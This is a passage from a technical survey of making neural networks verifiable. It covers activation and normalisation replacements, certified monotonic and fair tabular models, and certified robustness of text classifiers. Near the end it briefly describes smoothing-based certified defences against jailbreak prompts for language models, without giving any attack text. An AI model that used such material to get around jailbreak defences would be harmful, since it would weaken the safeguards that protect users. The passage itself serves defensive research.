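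Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the fine-tuning may have caused some of the loss. The nine-task comparison does not include models fine-tuned on the same text with their original activations. They did make that comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where Falcon scored 27.9% with ReLU and 27.7% with GELU. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

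ReLU also reduces the compute needed to run a model, because hardware can skip the weights that would multiply a zero. For Falcon, the estimated number of operations per token fell from 6.6 billion to 4.1 billion.

### ReLU in place of softmax

Wortsman, Lee and colleagues replaced softmax with a ReLU divided by the number of positions, L (*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, 2023). Softmax weights average 1/L because they add up to 1, and dividing by L keeps the new weights on a similar scale at the start of training. For images of a fixed size, L is a constant, so the division is linear.

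They trained small to large vision transformers for 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, without changing any other training settings. For a given amount of training compute, accuracy approached or matched that of softmax. They graph the comparison but don't give the gap as a number. Removing the activation, which leaves only products, lowered accuracy.

*Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) reports a similar swap in four variants of DeiT-S. With ReLU and a constant scaling factor, accuracy changed from 80.53% to 80.03%, 80.96% to 80.93%, 80.50% to 80.57%, and 81.13% to 81.24%, an average loss of less than 0.1 percentage points.

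Some replacements for softmax don't make verification easier. SimA divides the queries and keys by sums of their absolute values, which avoids exponentials but still requires dividing by uncertain quantities. Several attempts to train without this division all failed.

### Removing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation stabilises training, so researchers have removed it from language models after training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2. They fixed the standard deviation in each normalisation layer at its average at the time of replacement, which makes the layer linear. Removing every normalisation layer at once ruined the model, so they removed one at a time and fine-tuned between removals. An extra loss term penalised differences in the standard deviation between positions in the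 text.

The table compares these models with copies that kept layer normalisation and were fine-tuned for the same number of steps. Loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token on held-out web text.

| GPT-2 model | Parameters | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with normalisation | Loss without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
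| Medium | 355 million | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 774 million | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 in loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 2.5%. GPT-2 XL without normalisation still had a much lower loss than GPT-2 Large with it. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase, so Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation gives a small but lasting benefit.

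Removing normalisation also caused a more serious problem that doesn't show up in averages on familiar text. On The Pile, a broader collection, the average loss was 2.44 for the original GPT-2 XL and 130 for the version without normalisation. The medians were close, at 1.01 and 1.09, because the failure affected only a few sequences, on which the model was extremely overconfident. Filtering out texts with tokens absent from the web data reduced the average loss to 2.40. Because a proof covers every input, a few such sequences could matter more to a verifier than the small average increase on familiar text.

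*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a smoother procedure that fades out all the internal normalisation layers together. The resulting GPT-2 models had losses in the same range as Baroni and colleagues' models, but kept the final normalisation layer.

### How the penalty changes with model size

| Replacement | Model | Parameters | Change | When |
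|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU by ReLU | ConvNeXt during development | About 29 million in its final small version | None | Before training |
| GELU by ReLU | Softmax-free DeiT-S | About 22 million | −0.2 points | Before training |
| Softmax by scaled ReLU | DeiT-S, four variants | About 22 million | −0.50 to +0.11 points | Before training |
| GELU or SiLU by ReLU | OPT | 1.3 billion | Very similar | Before training |
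| GELU by ReLU | Falcon | 7 billion | −1.6 points | After training, plus 30 billion tokens |
| SiLU by ReLU inside the gate | Llama | 7 billion | −1.3 points | After training, plus 30 billion tokens |
| Layer normalisation by fixed scaling | GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Loss +0.014 to +0.067 | After training, plus 300 to 800 steps |

The larger losses at 7 billion parameters do not show that the penalty grows with size, because those models were trained with one activation and then adapted to another. Within the GPT-2 family, the penalty was highest for the smallest model but did not fall steadily as size increased. In the OPT family, Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted extra ReLUs after the normalisation layers, which lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points at 2.7 billion parameters and 1.2 points at 6.7 billion. Neither series suggests that the penalty grows with size, but both stop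 well below the largest current language models.

The losses from individual replacements may also add up, and these experiments do not measure the loss from making all the replacements in one model. Falcon with ReLU kept softmax and layer normalisation, GPT-2 without layer normalisation kept GELU and softmax, and the vision transformers of Wortsman and colleagues kept their normalisation layers.

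### What remains after every replacement

Even a transformer with all these replacements would not be piecewise linear, because attention would still multiply queries, keys and values. Each is a linear function of the layer's input, so within any region where no ReLU switches on or off, the layer's output is a polynomial of degree 3. The next attention layer multiplies three such polynomials, which gives degree 9. After 12 layers, as in GPT-2 Small, the degree could reach 3¹², or 531,441. A mixed-integer linear program cannot represent these products exactly.

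Piecewise linearity would not make proofs fast, since verification is NP-hard even for small ReLU networks. If GPT-2 Small used ReLU activations, it would have 36,864 ReLU neurons at each token position (12 layers of 3,072). A two-token input would involve more ReLU neurons than the larger CIFAR-10 network trained for consistent neuron behaviour, and αβ-CROWN certified only about a quarter of the images on that network.

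### The size of transformers that verifiers handle

The vision-transformer benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of two networks with about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that one has two layers and the other three, and that each has three attention heads. The designers kept the networks small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation because transformers are hard to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same two networks, so the benchmark did not grow between 2025 and 2026.

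The task is to prove robustness on CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1/255, within 100 seconds per image. The two transformers classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unmodified images correctly. A CNN7 network trained with MTL-IBP, from another benchmark in the 2026 competition, classifies 83.54% correctly, with 66.04% certified at a radius of 2/255. CNN7 has more than 100 times as many parameters, which probably explains much of the difference. A developer who chose one of these transformers because verifiers can handle it would therefore lose far more accuracy than they would expect from the component swaps.

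Parameter count alone is a poor guide to verification difficulty. The competition also includes image generators, some built with vision transformers, in a set of networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Their properties allow only five inputs to vary, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The competition's largest network is a convolutional ReLU network with 138 million parameters, and some of its properties allow changes to only a single pixel.

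Incomplete verifiers can handle larger transformers if the property is narrow. Liu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and a width of 512, which implies about 9 million weights outside the word embeddings. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each test, they allowed only one word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) to change, and searched for the largest change that the verifier could prove harmless.

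With one layer, their two-plane method did about as well as an earlier method that always used the same plane. With six layers, it proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large. Loose bounds on products therefore weaken the proofs more as transformers get deeper. Other researchers are trying to verify larger models, and Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 project on large GPT models.

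## Tabular data and small controllers

A network that predicts loan defaults from 28 facts about each borrower can work well with fewer than 10,000 weights. At that size, a solver can sometimes prove a property for every possible input, whereas the image proofs so far each covered only small changes to one photograph. The properties also differ from those for images, since a lender may require that a higher income never raises the predicted risk of default (monotonicity), or that changing only an applicant's race never changes the decision (individual fairness). An aircraft controller must never give unsafe advice in a given range of situations.

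The alternatives to restricted networks are also stronger on tabular data. Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, have long been the default choice there, so an ordinary network is not necessarily the best unrestricted model.

### How a solver proves monotonicity

A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the prediction. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) proves this for ReLU networks by checking that the lowest slope anywhere in the input range is at least zero. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron that is on adds its incoming weight times its outgoing weight to the slope, and neurons that are off add nothing. To find the lowest slope, a solver therefore needs one 0-or-1 variable per neuron, with inequalities that tie the variable to whether the neuron is on.

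An invented network outputs 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. Its slope is 2a − b, where a and b are 1 when the first and second neurons are on and 0 when they are off. The second neuron is on only when x is at least 0.5, where the first is on too, so the slope can't be −1, which would require a = 0 and b = 1. The possible slopes are 0, 2 and 1, so the output never falls as x increases. Checking the signs of the weights would not prove this, because the second neuron's output weight is negative.

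With more layers, the slope contains a product of on-off variables for every path through the network. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons each have 8,000 such paths. Liu and colleagues avoid these products by cutting a deep network into two-layer blocks and proving each block monotonic. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since a network can be monotonic even if some of its blocks are not.

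The training method penalises negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs per step. If the proof fails, the method multiplies the penalty's weight by ten and trains the network again. Verifying a two-layer block with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer.

### Accuracy of monotonic networks

An older method guarantees that a network is monotonic without using a solver, by requiring every weight to be at least zero and every activation to be increasing. But with ReLU activations, such a network can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off.

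Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) remove this limitation in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* with a layer that applies its positive weights to ReLU(x) and its negative weights to ReLU(−x). ReLU(−x) falls as x rises, so multiplying it by a negative weight makes the result rise with x. They prove that enough of these layers can approximate any monotonic function, so the design excludes only non-monotonic functions.

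The table compares monotonic models on three datasets. COMPAS contains criminal records from Florida, and the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The blog task is to predict how many comments a post will receive, and lower error is better.

| Monotonic model | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Blog comments, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% | 0.176 |
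| Non-negative weights, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 67.3% | 65.1% | 0.168 |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid, as tested by Sartor and colleagues | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 |
| Certified with a solver, Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.158 |
| Sartor and colleagues' layer | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 |

Liu and colleagues presented their method as more accurate than constraining weights to be non-negative, but the later paper's version of that baseline is more accurate than their method on COMPAS and the blog data. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) reports competitive results on the same datasets with very small Lipschitz-bounded networks. The choice among these designs makes little difference on COMPAS and the loan data.

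The table includes no unconstrained models, so it doesn't show how accuracy differs between the same network trained with and without the constraint. There seems to be no published figure for this gap on the loan and blog data, but other comparisons suggest it is small. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) reports that a monotonic additive model was as accurate on COMPAS as an unconstrained network, and *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) also found similar performance across methods. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) trained the same additive model on credit-card defaults with and without the constraint. With two inputs, accuracy barely changed. With all 24, test accuracy was slightly lower but training accuracy was not, which the paper attributes to chance.

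### Training for individual fairness

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) introduced LCIFR, which certifies fairness for one person at a time. An encoder network learns to give similar people nearly the same internal values, and a classifier makes the decision from those values. For each person, a mixed-integer solver finds a box that contains the encoded values of everyone who counts as similar. A second solver run then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. Certification averaged between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the dataset.

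How much performance the system loses when trained for fairness depends on which people count as similar. The narrow definition below lets similar people differ only in certain categories, such as race, while the broad one also allows slight differences in their numerical attributes. The baseline is the same system trained with no weight on fairness.

| Dataset | Accuracy, narrow | Certified people, narrow | Accuracy, broad | Certified people, broad |
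|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83.3% → 83.1% | 79.9% → 100% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 47.5% → 97.6% |
| COMPAS | 65.6% → 66.3% | 90.9% → 100% | 65.6% → 63.7% | 30.9% → 75.6% |
| Crime | 84.4% → 83.9% | 78.3% → 100% | 84.4% → 81.5% | 6.2% → 63.3% |
| German credit | 76.0% → 75.5% | 88.5% → 100% | 76.0% → 70.0% | 68.0% → 95.5% |
| Health | 80.7% → 80.9% | 64.1% → 99.8% | 80.7% → 80.7% | 24.7% → 97.3% |
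| Law school | 84.4% → 84.4% | 25.6% → 51.1% | 84.4% → 84.5% | 11.6% → 28.9% |

The average change in accuracy is almost zero under the narrow definition and a loss of about 2 percentage points under the broad one. The law-school networks lost no accuracy, but Ruoss and colleagues had given fairness little weight for those networks, and most people remained uncertified under the broad definition.

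A network that never receives a person's race cannot change its answer when only race changes, so deleting that input satisfies a narrow definition of fairness without any special training. Meeting this definition therefore need not reduce accuracy by more than the deleted attribute would have added. Ruoss and colleagues do not include this baseline in their main comparison.

Fairness is harder to prove for everyone, including people absent from the data. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes an ordinary income classifier for which a fairness verifier ran for 178 minutes and checked only 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space. It found unfair cases in 15 and was inconclusive in the other six. Zhang and Sun instead start from an untrained network that the verifier can prove fair, a step that took 2 to 38 minutes. They then randomise the sensitive attribute during training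 so that, on average, updates do not make the network depend on it.

Zhang and Sun's networks lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy on five of six datasets. Training on the income data took 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took more than four times as long. Zhang and Sun regard the trained networks as proven fair, but the guarantee is weaker than a verifier's. Their argument covers the average update and gives only a probability bound for the actual updates. They also ran the verifier on the starting networks but not on the trained ones.

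On COMPAS, Zhang and Sun's method lost 4.8 points and LCIFR lost 6.2, although Ruoss and colleagues had reported a gain of 0.7 for LCIFR. LCIFR's accuracy is almost the same in both papers, at 66.3% and 66.4%, but the ordinary network scored 65.6% in Ruoss and colleagues' paper and 72.5% in Zhang and Sun's. The 72.5% is also higher than any COMPAS accuracy in Sartor and colleagues' comparison, so Zhang and Sun may have prepared the data differently or had a favourable test set.

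### The aircraft controller

In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2021) trained binarized versions of a network that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They simplified one safety property to a single query by fixing the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would lose vertical separation. They then checked the binarized networks with a mixed-integer solver.

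| Network | Loss | Verification time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1,203 | 41.4 s | Property holds |
| Binarized, full-precision inputs | 2,174 | 2.4 s | Property violated |
| Binarized, 8-bit inputs | 1,634 | 5.7 s | Property holds |

Lazarus and Kochenderfer report that verification was about 20 times faster, which matches the result for the binarized network that violated the property, and finding one counterexample is often easier than proving that none exists. For the binarized network that satisfied the property, verification was about seven times faster than at full precision, and the loss was 36% higher.

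This is weak evidence for choosing a binarized controller because it comes from a single query. The paper also reports loss instead of how often the advice was correct, so it gives no accuracy gap. Its text contradicts its table by stating that neither network with full-precision inputs satisfied the property. Lazarus and Kochenderfer note that rounding the inputs can significantly change a controller's behaviour, and that they wanted only to measure the speedup.

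The same paper does report accuracy on handwritten digits. The binarized network classified 95.6% correctly, compared with 98.2% at full precision. At a radius of 0.1, verification was about 25 times faster, but certified accuracy was 6 points lower.

### Truth-table networks

A truth-table network limits how many inputs each unit can read. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) uses units that read at most nine yes-or-no inputs and produce one yes-or-no output. Nine inputs have only 2⁹, or 512, combinations, so a program can try them all and write the unit as an exact logical rule. For example, a unit might output "yes" if a person was born in the UK, did not attend university and is not married. The prediction is a weighted sum of the rules' outputs.

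The table compares these networks with ordinary networks and boosted trees. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Truth-table network | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, AUC | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.736 |
| Adult, AUC | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.913 |
| Home-equity credit, AUC | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
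| Diabetes, accuracy | 58.4% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| California house prices, error | 0.394 | 0.492 | 0.532 |

These results suggest that the restriction barely reduces accuracy, except on the diabetes data. But the competing models may have been poorly tuned, because XGBoost did worse on the house prices than a single decision tree, which had an error of 0.514.

Shortening the rules reduces accuracy further. The accurate model for home-equity credit had rules totaling about 104,000 conditions. A compact version with 574 conditions was 0.6 points less accurate, and on COMPAS a similar reduction lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

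*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) tested a newer version against a stronger competitor, TabM, a neural network that the paper describes as the best tabular model without pretraining. All three authors work for a company that sells TT-SPARSE, but their results include large losses.

| Dataset | TT-SPARSE, AUC | TabM, AUC | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.792 | 0.733 | 54 |
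| Heart disease | 0.931 | 0.924 | 11 |
| COMPAS | 0.730 | 0.731 | 9 |
| Income | 0.915 | 0.923 | 152 |
| Electricity | 0.882 | 0.967 | 99 |
| Jungle | 0.892 | 0.997 | 262 |
| Covertype | 0.855 | 0.980 | 194 |

TabM led by an average of 0.029 across all 14 two-class datasets. The gap could be larger when predicting numerical values. For bicycle rentals, TT-SPARSE explained 70% of the variation and TabM 95%. Neither truth-table paper measured how long it takes to prove a property of these tabular models, so it is unknown how much verification speed they gain in exchange for lower accuracy.

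### The gap to the best tabular models

Tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on many artificial tables, have replaced TabM as the strongest competitor and now lead TabArena, a public benchmark. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by Neuralk-AI, which makes such models, states that they were ahead of tuned tree ensembles on the leaderboard of 16 November 2026. Such a model reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

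TabArena is a demanding test, with 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Its leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one model beats another but not by how much (*Position*, 2026), so its ranking doesn't translate directly into an accuracy gap. There also seem to be no published TabArena results for certified monotonic, provably fair or truth-table networks. TT-SPARSE's average deficit of 0.029 against TabM is therefore the best available estimate of the gap between verifiable networks and the best models, and the gap to the leading models of 2026 is probably larger.

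The leading models would be much harder to verify. Neuralk-AI's two open models use attention, which multiplies uncertain values together, and have 27 million and 213 million parameters, compared with 23,112 in Liu and colleagues' COMPAS network.

### Noisy data, small test sets and constraints that fit

COMPAS appears in nearly all these studies and is a poor dataset for measuring a small loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested on 1,235 people, so the standard error of an accuracy near 69% is about 1.3 points. The margins of 0.1 or 0.2 points in the published tables reflect only the variation between repeated training runs. German credit has 1,000 records, and when a fifth of them are used for testing, classifying one applicant differently changes accuracy by half a point.

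Small test sets cannot explain every result. Zhang and Sun's health data has 218,415 records, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, and their fair network matched the ordinary one at 80.70% accuracy. The two probably matched because gender adds almost nothing to the information in the other inputs.

Larger models gain little on the loan data, which has 70,212 test cases. Liu and colleagues' validation accuracy was 64.70% with 1,082 parameters and 65.12% with 26,752, so restricting the weights is unlikely to reduce accuracy much. TT-SPARSE's results only partly fit this pattern. Three of its four largest losses on two-class data came where TabM's AUC was above 0.96, but it also lost 0.109 on road-safety data, where TabM scored only 0.885.

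Requiring a network to be monotonic may reduce accuracy little when the true relationship is monotonic. If risk rises with the number of past convictions, for example, the constraint excludes only wrong answers and can even reduce overfitting. *DIM* (2025) supports this with artificial data built to be monotonic, on which a penalty for violations did not make predictions less accurate, although a penalty does not guarantee that the trained network is monotonic. The evidence from real data is weaker, because the main comparisons of certified monotonic networks lack the unconstrained baseline that would show whether the constraint helped or hurt.

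## Certified training on text

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but a text edit replaces, inserts or deletes a whole word or character. To certify a text classifier against such edits, researchers first have to turn the list of allowed edits into a region over which they can bound the classifier's output.

### From word swaps to a box

Language networks represent each word as a vector, often of hundreds of numbers. Suppose an attacker may change "film" to "movie" or "picture", and "good" to "great" or "nice", in the review "The film was good". Each of these two words has three options, including the original, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 versions of the review. A program could check all nine, but a review with 20 words that each have three options has 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion.

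Interval arithmetic covers every version at once by taking the lowest and highest value of each number across the vectors for a word's options. This example uses invented two-number vectors.

| Word | Options | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | film (0.4, 0.3), movie (0.5, 0.5), picture (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| good | good (0.8, 0.3), great (1.0, 0.7), nice (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

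The resulting box contains all nine reviews, but it also contains points that match no review. For example, (0.5, 0.7) is inside the ranges for "good" but is not the vector of any word. These extra points can make a proof fail. Suppose the network subtracts each word's second number from its first, adds the results, and labels the review positive if the total is above 0. The lowest total among the nine reviews is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, for "The movie was great" or "The movie was nice", so the network labels all nine positive. But interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of (0.2 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.5, so the proof fails.

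The box is tighter if the network does the subtraction for each word before the program computes the ranges. The options for "film" then range from 0 to 0.1 and those for "good" from 0.3 to 0.5, which gives the exact lower limit of 0.3. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a layer to reshape word vectors in this way. Their convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development data when they drew the box after this layer, but at most 52.2% when they drew it before the layer or left the layer out.

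Giving all similar words the same vector would make proofs unnecessary but destroy too much information. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Proofs against any number of word swaps

Jia and colleagues tested models on two tasks. On IMDB, a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. On SNLI, it reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An attacker may replace any number of words, each with one of up to eight similar words, so the median IMDB review has 10³¹ possible versions.

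They trained each network normally, with four randomly altered copies of each example (data augmentation), and with an IBP loss.

| Task and network | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | With augmentation | With certified training | Accuracy under attack, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 0.8% | 3.5% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1% | 0.3% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
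| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 2.3% | 7.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4% | 1.4% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

An LSTM reads words one at a time and updates an internal state. Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's certified accuracy was lower because loose bounds can grow looser over many steps.

Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for the summed-vector network on SNLI. The IMDB network reached only 86% accuracy on unmodified training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help, so the loss does not seem to come from the network being too small. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

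Certified training took two to four times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

The experiments relied on several simplifications. The networks were small, and the SNLI attacker could change only the second sentence. At test time, a language model removed substitutions that made the text implausible. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside a 50,000-word vocabulary. If those words had been kept, a network could have gained certified accuracy by relying on them, because they had no allowed substitutes.

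### Proofs against a few typos or synonyms

A box around every word allows all the words to change at once, which is too pessimistic if an attacker can make only a few edits. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used a simplex, which is a tighter region.

Suppose one replacement moves the sentence's vector from x to x + d₁, and another moves it to x + d₂. Making both replacements gives x + d₁ + d₂, which is halfway between x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂. A region whose corners are x and the points x + 2d, for every single replacement d, therefore contains every sentence with up to two replacements. For up to three replacements, the program uses x + 3d. It passes each corner through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest result for each neuron, and uses interval arithmetic for the remaining layers.

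Huang and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. A typo could replace a character only with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. This left few enough allowed edits, up to 1.4 million for one sentence, that they could check every one and measure true robust accuracy. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the worst allowed edit.

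| Training | SST, up to 3 typos | SST, up to 3 synonyms | AG News, up to 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% / 10.3% | 84.8% / 69.8% | 89.5% / 65.1% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% / 13.7% | 85.4% / 71.6% | 88.4% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% / 25.8% | 85.0% / 74.6% | 90.5% / 81.6% |
| Certified | 74.2% / 73.1% | 81.7% / 76.5% | 87.6% / 87.1% |

Certified training lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 5.6 points relative to ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered it by at most 0.8 points, so nearly all of the loss came from making the networks verifiable, as on images. But the certified text networks were more robust than the adversarially trained ones, whereas on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the adversarially trained network withstood attacks better.

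As with images, accuracy under attack overstated robustness, especially for typos on SST. The adversarially trained network classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under the attack, but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues tried every typo. In one case the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped a network's prediction from negative to positive.

They expected interval bounds to loosen in deeper networks, and left recurrent and attention networks to future work.

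### Robustness figures that are not proofs

Some later papers describe results that come from attacks as "certified". Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise an upper limit on how much each output can change per unit of change in each input. Their convolutional network had 90.2% clean accuracy on IMDB, slightly above the 89.7% from ordinary training. They also report 84.3% "certified accuracy", but they measured this under one attack. Their limit could in principle certify individual reviews, but they do not report how many it certifies.

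Their comparison does suggest that IBP reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, IBP lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 63.1% for a convolutional network and from 74.7% to 54.3% for an LSTM. Training an LSTM with IBP also took almost five minutes per pass through the IMDB data, compared with 25 seconds for their own method.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a limit on how quickly that sensitivity changes. The reported accuracy on Yahoo! Answers rises from 67.3% to 90.7% under the same attack. But the 90.7% covers only texts that the new network had already classified correctly, and the network's clean accuracy was only 63.3%. Its accuracy under attack over all texts would therefore be about 0.907 × 63.3%, or 57%. The 67.3% seems to cover all texts, in which case the new method lowered accuracy under attack by about 10 points.

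### Pretrained models and random smoothing

By 2019, pretrained transformers such as BERT had become the usual starting point for text classifiers, but interval bounds work poorly on transformers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applied IBP training to BERT and got no usable certificates, because the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth. If each layer doubled the overestimate, BERT's 12 layers would multiply it by 4,096.

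Randomised smoothing can certify a prediction without bounding the whole network. A program uses the network to classify many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, a limited change to the original input cannot change that label. The program estimates the majority from a sample, so the certificate has some chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the label chosen by vote, not to the output of a single run of the network.

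One such method, SAFER, randomly replaces words with synonyms. Zhao and colleagues found that its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as it gained robustness. They attribute the drop to the random replacements, which link many words that have unrelated meanings.

Their own method, CISS, adds the noise after a small convolutional network has turned the text into a vector. Interval arithmetic gives a proven limit R on how far word swaps can move that vector. BERT then classifies 30,000 noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label's share is at least p, moving the vector by up to σ · Φ⁻¹(p) cannot change the winning label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 97.7%, this distance is about 2, so CISS certifies the text if R is at most 2.

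| Method | Certificate | Certified accuracy, Yelp | Certified accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, small convolutional network | Deterministic | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| IBP, BERT | Deterministic | No usable result | No usable result |
| SAFER, BERT | 99.9% confidence per text | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS, BERT | 99.9% confidence per text | 90.58% | 76.45% |

The IBP result on IMDB is lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, probably in part because Zhao and colleagues did not filter out implausible substitutions. CISS's clean accuracy appears only in a graph, but it must be at least as high as its accuracy under attack, which was 91.72% on Yelp and 78.29% on IMDB. Smoothing can therefore certify a pretrained model with less loss of accuracy than SAFER, but each certificate requires running BERT about 30,000 times.

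### Deterministic certificates in 2025

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) extended deterministic proofs to inserted and deleted characters. Its method, LipsLev, limits how much a convolutional classifier's scores can change per edit, instead of using a box, which cannot represent edits that change the length of the text. If the correct class leads by 2.6 and one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, two edits cannot change the label.

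LipsLev needs only one run of the network per text, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it is at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. On AG News, it certified 38.80% of articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. Huang and colleagues' networks reached 87.1% for two typos on the same dataset, but the set of edits they considered was far narrower. Allowing realistic typos can therefore reduce certified accuracy much more than the 2019 results suggest.

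*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), another deterministic method, checks large language models without changing their training. It bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt has a required property, such as containing no private data. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A separate program, the oracle, checks whether each finished answer has the property.

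Suppose finished answers that pass have a total probability of 55%, those that fail have 15%, and the remaining 30% is unresolved. The probability of a passing answer must then be between 55% and 85%. If a developer requires at least 90%, BEAVER has proved the prompt risky and can stop.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on sampling answers did. It doesn't change the model, so the model loses no accuracy, but each proof covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues assess a whole range of prompts by sampling from it, so those results are again statistical.

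### Statistical certificates for language models

Most other recent certificates for large models use smoothing, because it works with any model. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) uses 1,000 altered copies of each input to certify ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses smoothing to classify prompts as safe or harmful. The method repeatedly classifies random selections of a prompt's tokens. In a simplified example where an attacker has edited 5 of 100 tokens, a random selection of 10 tokens misses all the edits 58% of the time, while a selection of 50 misses them all 3% of the time. Keeping fewer tokens therefore strengthens the certificate but lowers accuracy, because the classifier has less text to work with.

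Other guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attacker. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt. The paper's guarantee assumes that changing at least k characters of the attacker's added text disables the attack with at least a stated probability. It would not cover an attack that tolerates more changes.

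### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

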